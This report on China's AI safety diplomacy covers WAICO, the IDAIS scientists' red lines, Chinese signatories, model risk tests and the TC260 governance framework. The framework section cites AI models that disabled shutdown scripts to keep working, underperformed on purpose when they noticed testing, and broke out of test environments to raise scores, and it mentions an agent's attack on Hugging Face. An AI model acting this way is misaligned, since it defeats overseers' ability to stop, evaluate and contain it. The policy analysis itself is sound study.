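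Analysts disagree most openly about what Beijing means by safety. Contacts close to China's regulators told Graylin that it means security and information control, and he found comparatively little attention to biological or chemical misuse. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) interprets "human control" similarly, as control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator. Paul Triolo, who contributed to the same Asia Society reports as Graylin, formed nearly the opposite impression at the same conference. He calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and believes Chinese thinking is beginning to include the risk of losing control of AI. A column that Jewish World Review carried also describes a shift in concern from what AI systems can say to what they can do.

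Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, argues in DigiChina's collection that cheap, open Chinese models give Beijing a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries depend on Chinese AI, from the models down to the equipment they run on. She sees WAICO as a way of pushing the Global South in that direction. Xi is betting that a Shanghai body will attract countries that cannot afford the best American models and dislike taking rules from institutions they did not build. If an international rule blocked the release of a Chinese model's next version, a hospital system or tax office that ran on the model would lose its upgrade, so it would have a practical reason to oppose the rule even without any loyalty to China.

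Yet Schaefer also expects China to tighten its own rules, with more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies can publish. She concentrates on competition rather than on how a bloc would vote, but her prediction fits poorly with the looser-limits argument, because Beijing would be imposing at home the kind of limit that its partners are supposed to resist abroad. Both could be true if China wanted to decide for itself which models were too dangerous, without other countries having a say. An international agreement might then require very little even as Chinese practice became stricter.

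### The case for little effect

1. Capacity building and catastrophic safety run on separate tracks.
2. Developing governments care most about capacity building, and China's offer addresses that.
3. The diplomacy takes up attention that governments might have given to severe risk.
4. The decisions that matter most for frontier AI happen inside the United States and China.
5. The offer therefore affects who can use AI, and leaves catastrophic thresholds where they were.

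The clearest sign of separate tracks comes from the UN's consultations before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026. Governments ranked capacity building first, while nearly every other group that took part ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A government can want both, and the ranking does not show how far apart the two were. But China is making its offer to governments, the participants who put safety lower.

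Brookings also summarizes a discussion it held a week after WAICO's founding, before the organization had had time to do anything. The unnamed participants thought WAICO was "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and suggested that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than by making diplomatic promises.

Chinese officials may also use "safety" in a sense unrelated to thresholds. Blablová finds that WAICO treats safety and governance as a matter of distributing AI to states that lack it, which Xi presents as preventing a "new historical injustice". Diplomats who used the word that way could agree on a great deal about safety without discussing dangerous capabilities.

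Nobody has measured whether the diplomacy crowds out work on severe risk. The argument that it does is plausible mostly because opportunities for that work are scarce. Brookings notes that the UN has a mandate to convene the Global Dialogue only once more, and many foreign ministries have few people who know about AI. The United States is competing for the same attention through Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The group added ten partners in June 2026, and one of them, Kazakhstan, signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. A state that joins both groups within a month probably wants what each can supply, and has not clearly taken a side on how dangerous AI may become.

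There is some evidence against crowding out. Several participants in the Brookings discussion thought the UN's scientific panel on AI had extended the Geneva meeting beyond capacity building to safety and security. If officials who come for the training also stay for the risk assessment, interest in capacity building could increase attention to risk.

The premise about decisions at home comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which argues that national and political self-interest inside the United States and China will guide the choices that matter most. Carnegie was writing about talks between those two governments, which it still considers vital because they can make both countries' systems safer. Applying its argument to third countries requires the further inference that if the United States and China can do little to change each other's decisions, Zambia and Laos can presumably do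 less.

Some of the best evidence that China's offer will have little effect comes from people who warn about China's influence. The Strategist notes that China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in outer space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but won little support even among countries that wanted binding rules. Basu doubts that developing states will align fully with Beijing, given how little China's and Russia's cyber diplomacy achieved over the past decade. MP-IDSA's *China’s AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from an Indian defence institute, finds that countries have bought Chinese digital technology without automatically accepting Chinese rules. If China cannot lead these states towards its own norms, it may also be unable to move them towards or away from limits on catastrophic risk.

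#### WAICO as a rival or a complement to the UN

Graylin sets out two readings of WAICO, and both can support the little-effect view. In the competitive reading, China built a parallel institution to set standards and lock in dependence on its technology before the UN produces anything binding, and the absence of the major Western democracies is intentional. In the complementary reading, WAICO does work that the UN wants done anyway. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing, and WAICO's plans for developing states look much the same, so the two programmes could be combined.

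Graylin concludes that the competitive reading is right about China's intent, but that the complementary reading is right about what WAICO will do. He therefore recommends that other governments engage with WAICO instead of boycotting it, for instance as observers or by helping to write its evaluation standards.

Neither reading involves WAICO defending or attacking a catastrophic risk threshold. The competitive reading describes a contest over standards and markets. On the complementary reading, WAICO would share the work of training and equipping poorer countries, and any discussion of severe risk could stay with the UN. Standards could change this, because a standard for testing dangerous capabilities would matter for thresholds even if its sponsors mainly wanted to win customers.

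Other analysts see WAICO as a caucus, which blurs the distinction between rival and complement. Basu expected China to use it to reach a preliminary consensus among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in CEIAS that WAICO need not replace existing forums, because members can get used to China's approach in Shanghai and then promote it elsewhere. A caucus strengthens whatever position its members already share, so it could help any of the three outcomes.

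Graylin holds the little-effect view only in part. He thinks Chinese regulators are unlikely to support proposals about loss of control, but may be more receptive to proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. If so, only some limits would be open to negotiation.

### Five questions that divide the views

1. **What do Chinese scientists support?** The case for stricter limits requires influential scientists to favour actual restrictions on what developers may build. If most of them want only more research and better tests, Beijing could follow their advice completely without accepting a red line.
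2. **How far has Beijing taken up those red lines?** Lu and Triolo see a real shift in official attention, while Graylin sees regulators who are still mostly concerned with information. An official text that named a forbidden capability, and the consequence of building it, would count for much more than another promise of human control.
3. **What do developing states ask for, and do they follow China?** They might regard frontier AI as a danger that others impose on them, or regard limits on it as one more refusal. They might also accept the training and then vote as they would have done anyway.
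4. **Can open models and wide access to technology coexist with strict limits on release?** If a rule could hold back only the few most dangerous models, China could offer its partners both access and safety. If it would also hold back the models those partners rely on, China would have to choose.
5. **Could a China-led coalition set catastrophic limits at all?** The arguments for stricter and for looser limits both assume that such a coalition could affect what frontier developers do. If it could not, the other four answers would matter much less, since even a united bloc would be voting on rules that the leading American laboratories could ignore.

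## The red lines Chinese scientists support

Some of China's most senior AI scientists have signed calls for hard limits on what developers may build. Most of these calls come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has held five meetings between Chinese and Western experts since 2023. But the Chinese signatories are a small group, mostly from a few universities and institutes, and nothing they have signed binds a company or a government.

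### The five meetings

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. Its conveners were Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the participants called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI.

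The group that met in Beijing in March 2024 drew up a list of five red lines, which IDAIS described as open to additions:

1. Replication or improvement: no system should have the ability to copy or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
2. Power seeking: no system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence".
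3. Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

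The scientists would prohibit the ability itself for replication, cyberattacks and deception, so a developer could cross those lines before anyone came to harm, but for power seeking they would prohibit only actions. The condition about human approval would let a company's models do most of the work of building their successors, as long as people approved and took part. The scientists also attached no numbers to "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", so a regulator would have to decide what those words mean.

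An AI system may already have crossed the red line on cyberattacks. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level, and a model at that level would almost certainly be over the line. The Beijing signatories wanted no such system to exist, but OpenAI continued developing Astra under tighter security.

The scientists also proposed ways to enforce the list. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. The burden of proof would fall on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. The signatories asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

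On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of 01.AI. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them.

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about how to keep developers from reaching the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing. Before releasing a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the model is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and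 governments could require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further.

The Venice signatories also wanted an international body where national safety authorities would agree on registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance. Governments would fund research into ways to verify other countries' compliance, such as audit trails in software and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories asked states to keep cooperation on safety separate from their wider competition over AI. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

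In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists focused on deception by AI systems. They warned that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. According to IDAIS, they called for mandatory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and global red lines that an international body would help verify. They also urged developers to design systems to be safe from the start instead of adding safeguards later. They again took their statement to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies.

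#### The turn to misuse in London

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, led to a narrower and more practical statement (full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). Its signatories were mainly worried about people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They expected that within a year, criminals and other non-state groups with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states previously had. They thought biological misuse was developing more slowly but would follow.

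For cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds together. A model that reached a threshold would have to undergo testing before release, and its developer might have to delay the release while defenders fixed the flaws the model could exploit. The signatories wanted to write this into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They considered delay especially important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall such a model after releasing it.

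For biology, the signatories proposed limiting the most dangerous capabilities and datasets to vetted users until society had better defences. Authorities would get early access to test risky systems, under graded oversight like that of high-security laboratories. Developers of open-weight models would filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, which the signatories called one of the few safeguards available for such models. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material.

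Loss of control was central to the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, but it appears in the London text only as a future danger, of which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. The London agenda may simply be easier to get governments to accept, which fits Graylin's impression of Chinese regulators, so the change doesn't mean the scientists have stopped worrying about loss of control.

### Who has signed

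Seventeen people based in China signed at least one of the first three IDAIS statements, judging by the affiliations IDAIS lists. Four signed in Oxford, 13 in Beijing and 12 in Venice. The 13 were just over half of the 25 Beijing signatories, so the five red lines had as much Chinese support as Western support.

| Name | Post | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and College of AI | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Global Call |
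| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, former president of Baidu | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Global Call |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences; dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Global Call |
| Zhang HongJiang | Founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
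| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Global Call |
| Fu Ying | Former vice-minister of foreign affairs | Beijing, Venice |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Director of BAAI | Beijing, Venice |
| Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor, Peking University | Beijing, Venice |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of BAAI, professor at Peking University | Beijing, Global Call |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive of Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | Beijing |
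| Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | Beijing |
| Tian Tian | Chief executive of RealAI | Beijing |
| Edward Tian | Chairman of China Broadband Capital, an investment firm | Beijing |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist of Zhipu AI, professor at Tsinghua | Venice, Global Call |
| He Tianxing | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; assistant professor at Tsinghua | Venice |
| Lu Chaochao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice |
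| Yang Chao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice |

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed in London, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the 2025 meeting.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, in the table's last column, is a separate appeal by civil society groups in France and the United States. Its organisers launched it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025 with more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). It now has more than 300 individual signatories and 90 organisations. Besides the six people in the table, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* includes Liang Zheng and Xianyuan Zhan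 of Tsinghua and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Four Chinese organisations have also signed: BAAI, Zeng's institute, Z.ai and the Shanghai AI Research Institute, which is separate from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Signing the Global Call commits people to less than signing the Beijing list. Its signatories ask governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026, but the campaign endorses no specific ones and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that the same six risks came up independently at workshops in five countries: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This overlap may help negotiators choose topics, but with less than four weeks left in 2026, governments have not agreed on any red lines of the kind the campaign wanted.

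### How one laboratory turned red lines into tests

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Alongside it came test results for 18 models, in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The framework has two kinds of limit. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning of a realistic path towards it. The two lines divide models into three zones:

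- green, where a developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it;
- yellow, where the developer needs stronger safeguards and must control how people use the model;
- red, where the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

Evaluators place a model by considering its deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that would make the harm possible. For example, the laboratory defines self-replication, the first item on the Beijing list, as an AI agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. To do this, the agent must copy its trained parameters, its application code and the software environment it runs in.

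For self-replication, the environment would be a system that gives the agent access to other computers, and the threat would come from the model itself. The capability would be the skill to move all the parts and get the copy running. A realistic scenario that combined the three would put the model at the yellow line. The red line would be an unacceptable outcome, presumably copies spreading faster than people could shut them down.

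The Beijing signatories would ban any model that could copy itself without permission. Under the framework, a developer may keep a model with some of that ability if it adds controls, and may resume work even on a model in the red zone once it has dealt with the danger. The framework's red line is therefore closer to a high threshold than to an absolute ban. It is also more useful to engineers than the Beijing line because it comes with tests.

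The laboratory tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, four American companies and Mistral of France. None crossed a red line. The results by risk were:

| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
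| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most models possibly yellow |

The laboratory also tested whether groups of AI agents would collude in fraud, but did not assign a zone for that. In its overall ratings, self-replication came closest to the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, the evaluators could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and they wanted more detailed work before claiming more. They also found that newer models' safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion were gradually worsening.

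The evaluators added no models after 10 July 2025, so these results cover systems now well behind the frontier. The finding on cyberattacks is the most outdated. Nine months later the London signatories, including Yao and Zhang, wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

#### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia AI tracks newer models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives each model a risk index for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* states that the highest index recorded had risen over the previous year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's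 Claude models had consistently low indices. These models were far from the least capable available, so the index evidently gives credit for safeguards.

The trend has since become much steeper. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, and on 12 August it announced in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Even a threefold rise would be a 200 percent increase, four times the largest in the 2025 report, though the new version may account for part of the difference. In May, Concordia had also found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, which slightly weakens the case for the London meeting's focus on misuse.

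### How strict the proposals are

In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by China's internet regulator, published a framework for governing frontier AI through the UN. Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work, with contributions from about 40 experts. According to AI Safety in China, they proposed joint restrictions on AI in sensitive work on missiles and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Countries would share evaluation tools and warn one another of dangers. In an emergency, an international protocol could require developers to suspend risky experiments and halt deployment.

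The table compares the proposals on the five senses of strictness.

| Proposal | Risks covered | Trigger | Stage | Consequence | Force and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2024 | Replication, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks, deception | Described in words | Development and use | Ban | Would need registration and international audits |
| Venice, 2024 | The Beijing list | Early-warning levels below the red lines | Training, release and after | Safety case, possibly outside approval | Would need independent audits |
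| Shanghai, 2025 | Deception, loss of control | Not yet set | Before and after release | Evaluation, monitoring, some bans | Would need an international body |
| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks, biological misuse | Capability levels, not yet set | Mostly release | Testing, delay, restricted access | Would need a legal compact |
| Global Call, 2025 | Very broad | Left to negotiators | Development, release and use | Ban | Would need an international agreement |
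| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, 2025 | Seven areas | Yellow and red lines with tests | Development and release | Safeguards, then suspension | Voluntary |
| World Internet Conference, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Discovery of a catastrophic risk | Experiments and release | Suspension | Would need a UN system |

The Beijing list has the harshest consequence, but the Venice proposals are probably the strictest that a government could put into practice. They would let outsiders block further training before a model reached a red line. California and New York require much less, and neither requires outside evaluation. If the Chinese government adopted the Venice proposals, it would have tighter rules than any American state.

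The London text is looser than the Venice one in some ways, because it covers fewer risks and mostly asks for delay. But there was more evidence of immediate danger when it was written, and a delay written into law could restrain companies more than a ban that nobody enforces. Only the Shanghai laboratory's framework comes with completed tests, but no developer has to follow it.

### How representative the signatories are

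At least ten of the 17 IDAIS signatories hold or have held posts at Tsinghua, BAAI or Shanghai AI Laboratory. People who attend a meeting about extreme risks are also more likely than their colleagues to worry about them. The signatures therefore show that some top Chinese AI researchers support red lines, but not how common that view is.

In April 2026, a broader group of sixteen Chinese scientific societies, in fields such as automation, electronics and computer science, used milder language in a joint initiative on AI governance. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026), they called for an open, fair, inclusive and effective global system, with human well-being as the guiding aim, and stressed the need for security. These terms are much closer to those of China's official documents than to the Beijing red lines.

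Some specialists rank the dangers differently. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term, though very severe. It also noted that Chinese safety tests focus more than foreign ones on compliance with domestic law, policy and values, and less on frontier risks. But hard limits also have support outside the IDAIS circle. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the central government to have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses extreme risks.

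Companies are the weakest part of the coalition. Of the 17 signatories, only Zhang Peng, Tang Jie and Li Hang work for major developers of language models, and two work at the same company. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent appears in the table. Z.ai, the one developer to sign the Global Call as an organisation, has become more open about how it assesses risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The index's reviewers still found that the industry's disclosures were inadequate and that important risks received too little attention.

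More Chinese companies have made general promises. Seventeen, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that closely resembled the Seoul summit's. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A company that hasn't yet published a safety policy seems unlikely to volunteer for the Venice regime.

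The signatories' influence comes more from their positions than their numbers. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association with Yao, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, so the government has chosen some signatories of the strictest texts to speak for China abroad. Zhang Ya-Qin, a founder of the IDAIS series, claimed in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, had drawn on its statements in writing policy, but he gave no examples.

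### What the statements offer developing states

Developing countries get little attention in the IDAIS statements. No one listed as signing the first three holds a post in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. In Beijing, the scientists wanted to govern advanced AI inclusively and to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading while "ensuring broad access to the benefits", but they did not explain how to do both. In London, they gave the main responsibility for coordination to the United States, China and other places with significant AI capabilities, but asked governments to pay particular attention to regions whose weak biosecurity creates risks for everyone.

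The World Internet Conference experts went further, objecting that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border testing of frontier models. They wanted more governments involved. The Global Call has also found supporters in poorer countries, including Brazil's technology ambassador, a judge on Senegal's supreme court and civil society groups in Nigeria, Nepal and the Gambia. They signed as individuals and organisations, so their signatures are weak evidence of how their governments would vote.

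Those governments could be reluctant to accept some of the London proposals. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, notes that developing countries already struggle to get access to biological databases important for safety. Limiting dangerous datasets to vetted users might make access harder still unless scientists from these countries could pass the vetting too.

The Beijing and Venice proposals would also give developing states leverage that the signatories don't discuss. Shutting a country or company out of global markets works as a penalty only if importing countries take part. If Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria kept buying from a developer that had crossed a red line, the sanction would be much weaker. By refusing to buy, they could pressure that developer without having a frontier laboratory of their own.

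## How far Beijing's official position has taken up those red lines

By September 2026, Chinese officials had come to describe publicly most of the dangers on the red-line list that scientists drew up in Beijing in 2024, but they had not made any item on it a binding limit on what a developer may build. Companies' legal duties had changed very little over those two years.

### How the scientists' ideas reached officials

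The scientists' best-documented influence comes from their advisory posts. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that a committee Xue Lan chaired for the science ministry published ethical norms for AI in 2021. One norm was to ensure that AI is "always under human control", and China used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative two years later. The phrase may well have passed from Xue's committee to the diplomats, but that is a guess based on the wording and the dates. IDAIS can hardly have been the source, since it first met in the same month China published the Initiative.

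Other signatories also have standing with the state. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, and Xi Jinping praised Andrew Yao's scientific work in a public letter. That praise does not show that Xi agrees with Yao's warnings. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Yao said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The organisers of IDAIS say its scientists have also briefed senior officials twice, but the effect of the briefings is unknown.

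In July 2024, four months after the scientists agreed on their red lines, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating an AI safety supervision system. Some observers took this as a response to frontier risks, but Singer and colleagues are more cautious. Although the party listed the goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, its official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

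#### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The scientists gained a formal platform in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. Its Chinese name uses the word "network", which is more accurate because it links existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become China's AI safety institute, and a network meant the government did not have to choose between them.

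Among texts with some official backing, the Association's founding document is the closest to what the scientists proposed. AI Frontiers reports that the document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The statement from the IDAIS meeting in Venice had proposed the same thing five months earlier, and four of the people who built the Association (Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying) had signed it. The overlap in people and wording is strong evidence that the idea came from the Venice statement.

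It is much less clear whether the government adopted the idea along with the organization. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs the Association, but their exact relationship is unclear. In 2025 the Association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Its main job was to represent China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Unlike the British institute, it was not set up to test models.

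Some of its members do test models, and Paul Triolo, whose account Graylin and colleagues include, was impressed by Shanghai AI Laboratory's work when he visited the July 2026 conference. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to another developer's model before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. The Venice scientists wanted outsiders to be able to block further training, but apparently nobody in China has the authority to act on an evaluation.

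Analysts disagree about how much the scientists influence policy. Singer and colleagues thought a 2025 speech by Xi suggested that the group might be shaping leaders' thinking, but also judged that the government backed the Association mainly to have a place in global talks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more skeptical, finding that many academic debates "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". In ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker said that AI safety had risen much higher on the leadership's agenda but that leaders "haven't made up their mind" about it. The speaker's view fits the evidence best because it explains why the language keeps getting stronger without new obligations.

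### Three versions of the safety framework

Catastrophic risk has entered official guidance mainly through the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 publishes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. According to the official Chinese-language announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee brought in the regulator's own data and technology centre, a cyberspace research academy, other institutes and companies for the latest version. The announcement lists no individual experts, so any direct role for the IDAIS signatories is supposition.

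In version 1.0, published in September 2024, the committee already listed loss of human control and lower barriers to making biological and chemical weapons among the risks. It published version 2.0 a year later, after advances in AI that it described as "beyond expectation" (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The main addition was a scale of five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious" (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

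TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The framework says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will escape their foresight and control. One of its five governing principles is about preventing loss of control. It also describes specific dangerous behaviours, several of which match the scientists' list.

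| Beijing red line, 2024 | Closest description in the safety framework |
|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | AI is beginning to improve itself recursively (3.0) |
| Power seeking | Models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorization (3.0) |
| Weapons | AI may lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons (1.0) |
| Cyberattacks | Agents may decide to attack a system and do so on their own (3.0) |
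| Deception | Models may deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities (3.0) |

The drafters cite models that reportedly altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to stop. They also cite models that noticed they were in a test and deliberately did worse, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last example closely resembles the July 2026 attack by an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

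The scientists wrote that no system should have these abilities or behave in these ways, while the committee writes that systems might do so and that people should guard against it. The committee wants China to study norms on catastrophic risk that could gain consensus, which implies that China has not yet settled on any. It also calls AI innovation the first priority, which no IDAIS statement does.

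#### Grades instead of red lines

The five-level scale is the part of the framework most like a set of thresholds, but the committee grades risk by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. This works well for ordinary products, since a hospital's diagnostic system deserves more scrutiny than a shopping assistant, and a service with 100 million users deserves more than one with 100.

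The grading works less well for catastrophic capabilities. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if only a few people have it and none of them works in a sensitive industry. Of the three criteria, the level of intelligence is closest to a capability threshold, but the committee doesn't name a particular ability in its principles or say that a developer who reaches it must stop. It says only that safety measures should match the grade.

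Such a rule would not bind anyone even if it appeared elsewhere in the document, because the framework "is not mandatory", as Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen still expects regulators to use it as a benchmark, which could matter in China because companies there have good reason to follow guidance from the agency that regulates them. The Carnegie Endowment similarly suggested that version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

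The phrase "red line" does appear in official media. In a state television interview with Wen, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer says that version 3.0 draws red lines around how people download and use open-source models. These red lines ban certain actions by users, whereas the Beijing scientists mostly wanted to restrict what the models themselves can do.

### The regulator's warnings of September 2026

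Two weeks before the framework came out, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration gave the regulator's clearest warning so far. Wang, a deputy head of its cybersecurity bureau, told a press conference that the risk of "extreme loss of control" was emerging and called for a high level of vigilance. 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) has the full list of five risks:

1. technical weaknesses in AI, such as opaque reasoning and bias;
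2. leaps in capability, including the ability to find software flaws, and the loss of control that may follow;
3. AI agents with wide access to people's computers;
4. misuse, including false information, breaches of research ethics and the loss of jobs;
5. "technology hegemony" by certain countries.

The second item is close to what the London scientists had written about cyberattacks five months earlier. Wang pointed to recent cases in which agents escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. The regulator could therefore have reached its view from news of those cases, independently of the scientists.

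Biology gets much less attention. Wang said that AI makes it easier to enter fields such as biology and genetics, which could lead to breaches of research ethics. Concordia AI's newsletter fairly presented this as a warning about AI and biological risk, but Wang did not mention weapons or epidemics, and he listed the problem between misinformation and unemployment. China's arms control white paper of late 2025 had a similar gap. It warned about combining AI with dual-use chemicals but left out other ways that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, as AI Safety in China noted.

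On 15 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that someone would use AI to make biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China took all of AI's inherent and secondary risks seriously, wanted to prevent misuse and loss of control, and had just published the new framework. He did not mention biology in his answer, which Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, reported in full. The omission is strange, given that Chinese scientists had signed detailed proposals on the subject in April.

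Wang's fifth risk, "hegemony", included export controls and false reports of tests on other countries' AI models, which Wang said certain countries publish to smear them. Foreign testers sometimes have political motives. But if the regulator comes to regard any unfavourable foreign test as an attack, China will find it hard to accept the international audits that the Beijing scientists proposed.

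### What binds Chinese developers

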